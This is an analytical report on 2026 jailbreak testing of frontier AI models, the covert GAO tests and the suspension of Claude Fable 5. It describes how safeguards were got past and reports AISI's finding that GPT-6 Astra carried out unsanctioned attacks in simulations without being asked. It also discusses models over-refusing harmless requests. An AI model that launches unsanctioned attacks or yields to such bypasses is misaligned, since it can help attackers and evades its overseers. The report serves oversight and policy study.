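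OpenAI reports that with the best jailbreak from this search, the one described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking off, 10.0% with the original safeguards on, and none after repairs. Even a 10% success rate can be useful to an attacker. Someone trying to break into one particular bank will usually fail, but an attacker willing to break into any of 100 companies may only need the model to succeed on a few.

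Repairing one jailbreak doesn't stop others that depend on different weaknesses, and AISI's repeated successes suggest that GPT-5.6 had several.

It would be more useful to know how many jailbreaks are left. Testers could estimate this the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing some, then checking how many in the next catch have marks. Suppose two teams each find 10 jailbreaks independently. If five are the same, there are probably about 20 that teams like these could find, and they have found 15 of them. If only one is the same, there are probably about 100, and they have found 19.

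This method assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find, but teams tend to find the easiest ones first, so the estimate will usually be too low. It would still be more informative about the remaining risk than a list of fixed jailbreaks. OpenAI had four private organizations attack the same model in the same weeks, but it didn't report in its system card how often they found the same jailbreaks.

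### GPT-6 Astra's stronger refusals

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI put much more effort into training the model itself to resist jailbreaks. It tested resistance with a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to get past GPT models. The figures below show how often each model refused these prompts with the outer classifiers off.

| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
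|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The improvement in biology is very large, but the test exaggerates it. OpenAI designed the prompts to make its earlier models fail, so newer models look better by comparison.

OpenAI had also trained Astra against some of the attackers that wrote the prompts. To check whether the training worked more generally, it took half of the prompts in each set from an attacker it hadn't used in training. It published only the combined scores, but these are enough to work out the minimum refusal rate for the new attacker. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall, so even if it refused every prompt from the attackers used in training, it must have refused at least 83% from the new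 one. For severe biology prompts, the minimum is about 96%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to attackers that weren't used in training.

Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could adjust their approach over several turns. Under OpenAI's scoring, a model that faces 20 attempts passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is closer to facing a persistent attacker than a test with a single attempt at each prompt.

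A high refusal score can also mean that a model refuses legitimate requests. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on the cybersecurity prompts, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's better scores may reflect this tendency.

Tests by the nonprofit SecureBio show a similar trade-off in biology. Astra refused more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked more of the harmless ones, 4.7% compared with 1%. SecureBio has also pointed out that some answers the safeguards let through can be much more dangerous than others, so halving their number doesn't necessarily halve the risk.

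### What testers did and didn't find in Astra

In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company added safeguards against them and continued to test those safeguards. None of the older cybersecurity jailbreaks or variations that OpenAI tried led to a successful exploit on its benchmark.

OpenAI counted about 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of this search. This newer figure can't be compared with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6 because it leaves out the rest of the search and all the computing power used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says that its attackers had become more efficient.

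Four private organizations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock help that the policy forbids, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserved. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak first had to produce prohibited output on several test cases. It's unclear whether the new criteria are stricter, so the better result could be partly due to the change in criteria. But Astra is also much better at refusing prohibited requests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

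OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguard testing doesn't include a jailbreak attempt by AISI. Such an attempt would be especially informative, because AISI's jailbreaks were the most serious public findings about GPT-5.6. AISI did examine Astra before its release, but it had limited time and was measuring abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. Later in September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Because the model did this without being asked, the result gives little indication of whether a user could get past its safeguards.

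SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, refused every test request for help evading biosecurity screening. This result is encouraging but covers only that one narrow subject.

### The US government's covert tests

The companies in the tests so far all knew they were being tested. In spring 2026, staff at the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, secretly tested the four most-used AI platforms: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The GAO published the results in October as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

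GAO asked two of the platforms for help with a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two for help with a physical attack on the electrical grid. All four gave detailed plans, each in less than 12 hours. GAO staff then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was good enough to plan and carry out an attack.

Every platform's safeguards at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. GAO got around them with common techniques and without the classifier labels or policy documents that OpenAI gives its testers, so its results are a better guide than AISI's to what an ordinary user can do.

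Some of this also applies to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI expects frequent refusals and bans to wear down anyone seeking help with a biological weapon. GAO's staff met similar obstacles and still finished within 12 hours. A biological weapons project would need help for much longer, which would give the company more chances to notice and act. But the tests show that a safeguard can detect a suspicious request without stopping the person who made it.

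The success rate doesn't carry over to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, because companies have built their strongest classifiers for those subjects. OpenAI's first check, for example, looks for them, so a request about attacking a power station with firearms might never reach the slower second check. For such a request, the platforms may have relied mostly on the model's own refusals and on general moderation, which are easier to get past. Explosives are less clear, because questions about them can overlap with chemistry.

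The tests also came before Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra, so they can't show whether the newer safeguards would have done better.

GAO's check on the plans did not measure how much the platforms helped. A workable plan can contain little that a determined person couldn't find with a search engine. To measure uplift, GAO would have had to ask a second group to make similar plans without AI, then compare the two sets. That comparison matters less for a bombing plan that anyone could assemble from public sources than for advice on rescuing a failed virus experiment, where AI companies believe their models can add the most.

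### Why the results can't be ranked

The time testers took to get past the safeguards is not a reliable way to rank these models. GPT-5.5 had the shortest time, at six hours, and GAO's four platforms took up to 12. But one of those platforms was ChatGPT, which may well have been running GPT-5.5 at the time, so a ranking could list the same model twice, in different places.

The times differ because the testers had different goals. AISI's specialists wanted a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query they had, while GAO's staff wanted one workable plan from each platform. The "thousands of hours" for Fable 5 is the total that many teams spent without success, so it can't be converted into the time one team would need to succeed.

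Testers also report effort in different units. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours to produce a jailbreak that worked on 10% of tasks, while AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks within hours. These results don't give a way to convert GPU-hours into hours of expert time, especially as the experts could see inside the safeguards.

Measurements of how much skill a model keeps after a jailbreak are also inconsistent. AISI used public benchmarks, and a model may do well on those partly because the flaws, or discussions of them, were in its training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. OpenAI suspected that earlier exposure had inflated the score, so it built a version from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra's best success rate was 31.5%. A jailbroken model could keep its score on the older test by recalling solutions and still lose much of its ability to find new ones.

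Test results also depend on which attacks the testers choose. In November 2026 AISI published a case study of how this choice can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. The study covered monitors that check for misbehavior by AI models themselves, but the same problem applies to jailbreaks. A safeguard that stops every attack in one set may do badly on another, and each company's testers choose their own set.

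The published results also don't name every system tested. GAO assigned each platform a letter at random, so readers can't tell which platform gave which plan. AISI says it doesn't intend its trends report to compare particular models or developers.

A fair ranking would require the same testers to attack every model in the same month, with the same requests, access and amount of time. FAR.AI partly does this for its leaderboard by using one automated toolkit on all the models it covers. The testers would also have to count how many harmless requests each model blocked, or the most restrictive model would have an unfair advantage. They would need to repeat the tests often, because a company can replace a classifier in less than three weeks, as Anthropic did in June.

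## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the role of government testers

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic shut it off for every customer. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government had responded with export controls. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

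### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. Anthropic had wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the administration had responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its models. The two sides then disagreed over who could use Mythos, the version for approved partners. Officials had accepted a list of 111 organizations, but Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

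In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened export controls over a company of this kind. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut the company off without such a threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday, June 9. By Thursday, Amazon's researchers had found the bypass and reported it to Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested at least $13 billion. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the bypass that day on a call with the White House about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's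 rivals. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes Amazon's approach sound more deliberate. Its sources say that Amazon called officials to share its report, and that at least five other companies called too.

On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, effective immediately, to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

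Export controls are an odd response to a jailbreak. Taken literally, the directive let any American keep using Fable 5, including one who knew the bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, which approved partners were already using without the cyber safeguards, so they had nothing to bypass. The administration was probably at least as worried about who could reach the underlying model as about the bypass. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* supports this reading and raises the possibility that China could copy the model by training another model on its answers.

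The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed these powers for publicly available AI systems that people use over the internet. The government lifted the controls before any court ruled on them.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X that weekend. He said the government had received a warning that someone could jailbreak Fable 5, and that when officials told Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the risk minor and refused to fix it. Sacks added that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and thought the problem "should be easily resolved". Anthropic's version differs on almost every point:

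| | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Already worried about foreign access to Mythos | Told the government about the June 9 date several times and heard no objection |
| Friday's talks | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the model | The government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and didn't explain the threat |
| The bypass | Unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | Was simple, and gave nothing that other models couldn't |
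| Anthropic's response | Dismissed the problem and wouldn't fix it or pause access | Never refused to resolve it |

Much of this comes from unnamed people on both sides, but the two versions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic plainly thought the finding was minor and didn't want to withdraw a product over it. An official who reports a security problem and is told it isn't real will reasonably conclude that the company is refusing to fix it. But nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the models was the only way to meet the deadline.

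The administration also had some reason to be alarmed. Anthropic had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release, and only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. A report of a flaw in those safeguards deserved urgent attention. A voluntary pause over the weekend, while engineers from both sides read Amazon's report, might have harmed Anthropic much less than the suspension did. The government could have asked for a pause more easily if it had explained its concern.

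### What the bypass produced

Amazon hasn't published its report. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who helped create the Pentagon's program for rewarding people who report security flaws. She described Amazon's report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it helped with closely related defensive work. The researchers then turned the results into scripts for testing repairs, working by hand in several steps. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

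That last part seems to have caused the most concern. People familiar with Amazon's worries told Axios that the worries centered on such proofs of concept, which a criminal can develop into an attack (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Moussouris agrees that the test scripts could lead to a proof of concept after several more stages of work.

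Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and could write the same demonstration. If that is right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the results in Amazon's report.

The comparison shows less about what else the bypass could do. Even if the finding was harmless in itself, the same technique might have worked for more dangerous requests. Trying the bypass on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't would help test this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't include a result from such a test.

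Anthropic's later decisions make the original alarm look excessive. In September, it began letting all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, which is much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do.

### The demand for safeguards nobody can bypass

Lutnick's letter didn't say what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could get around. The government hasn't published such a demand, so officials may have privately asked for something less strict.

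Security experts called this standard unattainable because no current language model can meet it and nobody could confirm that a developer had. *On Fable and Export Controls*, by AI Village, a group that runs public AI hacking events, describes jailbreaks as a fundamental limitation of the technology and argues that no government could apply a standard of perfect resistance consistently. Testers can prove that a bypass exists by finding one, but if they find none in thousands of hours, a customer could still find one later.

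Moussouris's more specific objection is that Amazon's requests worked because they were defensive, and that a model can't refuse them without becoming worse at repairing software. On this view, no improvement in the classifier would help much, and Anthropic couldn't vet users instead, because Fable 5 was for the general public.

A ban on any model with a known bypass would also have removed Fable 5's competitors. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in only six hours, a far broader failure than the one Amazon reported, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. That position is coherent, since a bypass matters more when the model is more dangerous. But it means the government has to decide how easy a bypass may be at each level of capability,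 because requiring that bypasses always be impossible would prevent the release of any powerful model.

Many security professionals thought the suspension did more harm than the bypass. Nearly 150 of them signed an open letter, organized by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to reverse the suspension. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* quotes the letter's description of Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories argued that the government was taking a tool away from defenders while attackers still had their own tools.

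The letter's argument does not fit well with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. If the claim is true, the suspension hurt defenders more than the letter implies, but the government also had more reason to worry about who else could use the model.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington that weekend. The first talks ended on Tuesday, June 16, without a deal. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. These organizations run and defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The government lifted all the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

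So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, because it could check a list of organizations but had to rely on classifiers to limit what the general public could do with it.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and attempts were independent, someone who tried the technique 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If officials did begin by asking for perfect safeguards, they ended up accepting a good but imperfect fix for one known weakness.

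This repair also caused more false positives for harmless users. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh them against the 99%. Moussouris had predicted this outcome. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos and have to use the weaker fallback model when the classifier flags a request. She also expects other American developers to block too much so that the government doesn't single them out next. Controls on one company could therefore make every company's models less useful, and there would be no rule for anyone to challenge.

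According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also called both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company, but Anthropic reported its judgment without the test results. If the researchers did think that highly of the original safeguards, it's hard to see why the bypass justified a complete suspension. However, they may have reached that view only after the controls were in place, or they may have considered the safeguards strong but the remaining risk still too high.

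### The NSA's tests of Mythos

A separate story about the NSA made the bypass sound much worse than it was. On June 11, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

Officials later gave a milder account. One told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours during a test, which doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Another told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-teaming exercise on internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The NSA declined to comment to the Associated Press.

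Even if Warner was completely right, this was a test of what Mythos can do. The testers had permission to attack the networks and had access to the model through Project Glasswing. They were looking for vulnerabilities in government computers, so the results don't show whether a member of the public could get the same help from Fable 5. Amazon's researchers did test Fable 5's safeguards, but on flaws so simple that weaker models could find them too. Neither test showed that a model capable of breaking into classified systems has safeguards that anyone can switch off.

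If the NSA has found a way to bypass the safeguards, that finding isn't public. The NSA may well have found some, since it has the skill and the access, but the only bypass publicly linked to the suspension is Amazon's.

Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 when the controls took effect, though they may have kept earlier versions. The agency had been using Mythos Preview since at least April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even though the Pentagon, which oversees it, considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

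### The June executive order

Ten days before the directive, Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The agencies had until August 1 to set this up, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

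A participating developer works with the government to find out whether its new model is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government early access and helps choose trusted partners, who also get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to allow for up to 30 days of government access when planning a release.

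Participation is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that has to approve new drugs. Sacks opposed licensing because he thought it would let the biggest companies shape the rules to their advantage. The final text states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

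That clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it only stops officials from using the order to require a license. The Fable directive relied on export-control powers that the government already had. A developer can decline the testing, but it now knows that the government can shut down a model within a day. One person familiar with the directive told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly describes the system as "voluntary in form".

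The benchmark also measures only how capable a model is in cybersecurity, not how well its safeguards hold, and it doesn't cover biology or chemistry. Besides giving government testers early access to its safeguards, Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and contribute computing power for the tests.

Earlier testing wouldn't necessarily have prevented the June crisis. The US government and others had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found something new within two days. Testers will always miss some bypasses, so the government and developers also need to agree in advance on how to respond to those found after release. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon and others to help with that.

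### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The offices that advise the president on cybersecurity and on science made the request while they were still building the testing system Trump had ordered.

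A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable directive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 to the public a couple of weeks later. OpenAI made it generally available on July 9.

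OpenAI's customers lost much less than Anthropic's, because they only waited a little longer for something they had never used, while Anthropic's lost a tool in the middle of their work. A staged release also gives defenders a head start. But the word "approved" is hard to reconcile with a voluntary system. If Lutnick wanted every agency's approval before the release, OpenAI was in practice asking for permission, whatever the order called it.

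The release also suggests that the government had dropped any demand for perfect safeguards, at least for OpenAI. The universal jailbreaks that the UK's institute found in GPT-5.6 were by any ordinary measure more serious than Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, and the institute expected to find more even after OpenAI's repairs. There may be a good reason for treating the two models differently, such as what each can do or how quickly OpenAI responded, but the government hasn't published one.

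### The NSA and unreleased models

The NSA's role grew over the summer. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). DiMolfetta reported that the NSA was playing a key part in the voluntary testing program, but the deputy director didn't say which companies had joined.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on December 6, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The article compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and said that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

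He also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration had asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all three companies did.

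Such a pause goes well beyond a classifier because it stops a company from developing a capability, rather than restricting what users can get from a finished model. It therefore protects against theft, which no classifier can do. But it also delays research that defenders may need, since they can't replace weak encryption until someone finds out that it's weak.

A joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic supports part of VandeHei's report. On December 5, the companies said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though these did not pose an immediate threat. His claim about rejected models has much less support. He doesn't name the models, the companies or his sources for it, and "rejected or pulled back" could mean anything from a permanent ban to a delay of a few days. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may be among the models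 he counted.

The NSA responded on December 8 that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work as helping the companies protect their models, research and staff from foreign spies. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency didn't say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

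The statement, as Lotz quotes it, also doesn't make clear whether the NSA reviews unreleased models or whether the government has rejected any. VandeHei attributed the rejections to "the administration", so the NSA's denial could be accurate even if he is right about them. The quoted statement shows only that the NSA disputes his description of its purpose.

### Secrecy and accountability

Some of this secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and foreign governments could learn which attacks the agency considers hardest. Nobody should publish a working bypass before the developer has fixed it. Companies may also be more willing to share bad news in private, as they apparently were about encryption. VandeHei himself considers the NSA's involvement "smart, proactive thinking".

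These reasons explain why the government would hide the contents of a test, but not why it would hide that it rejected a model or its general reasons for doing so. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for its risk categories. An American developer may not know where the threshold is until the NSA says its model has crossed it.

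Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In June, outsiders could question the government's reasoning because Anthropic had Amazon's report and could show it to Moussouris, run the same tasks on other models, and publish the results. If the NSA had found the bypass and classified it, Anthropic might not have been free to do these things, and the public would have had to decide whether to believe the government or the company.

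The government's assurances aren't enough, because outsiders have reason to suspect political motives. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation, and after the suspension the administration dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. These remarks don't prove that politics influenced the directive, but an administration that decides in secret can't easily show that politics played no part, even when its technical reasons are good.

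The NSA has conflicts of interest as well. It has used Mythos, reportedly lobbied for restrictions on it, and now decides which models the testing system covers. It also breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, so it could benefit from keeping a powerful hacking model from others. It may still be the best-qualified tester in the government, as VandeHei argues, but these conflicts are a reason to have somebody else review its decisions.

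Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an obvious interest in such protection, having just lost its best product for 18 days, but its rivals and the public would benefit too. The law could let a developer appeal to a reviewer with a security clearance, and require the government to publish a short notice once the problem is fixed.

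For Fable 5, the notice might have said that an outside company had found a narrow bypass, that the bypass exposed software flaws weaker models could also find, and that a new classifier had resolved the problem by June 30. These details wouldn't have helped an attacker, and Anthropic has already published all of them.
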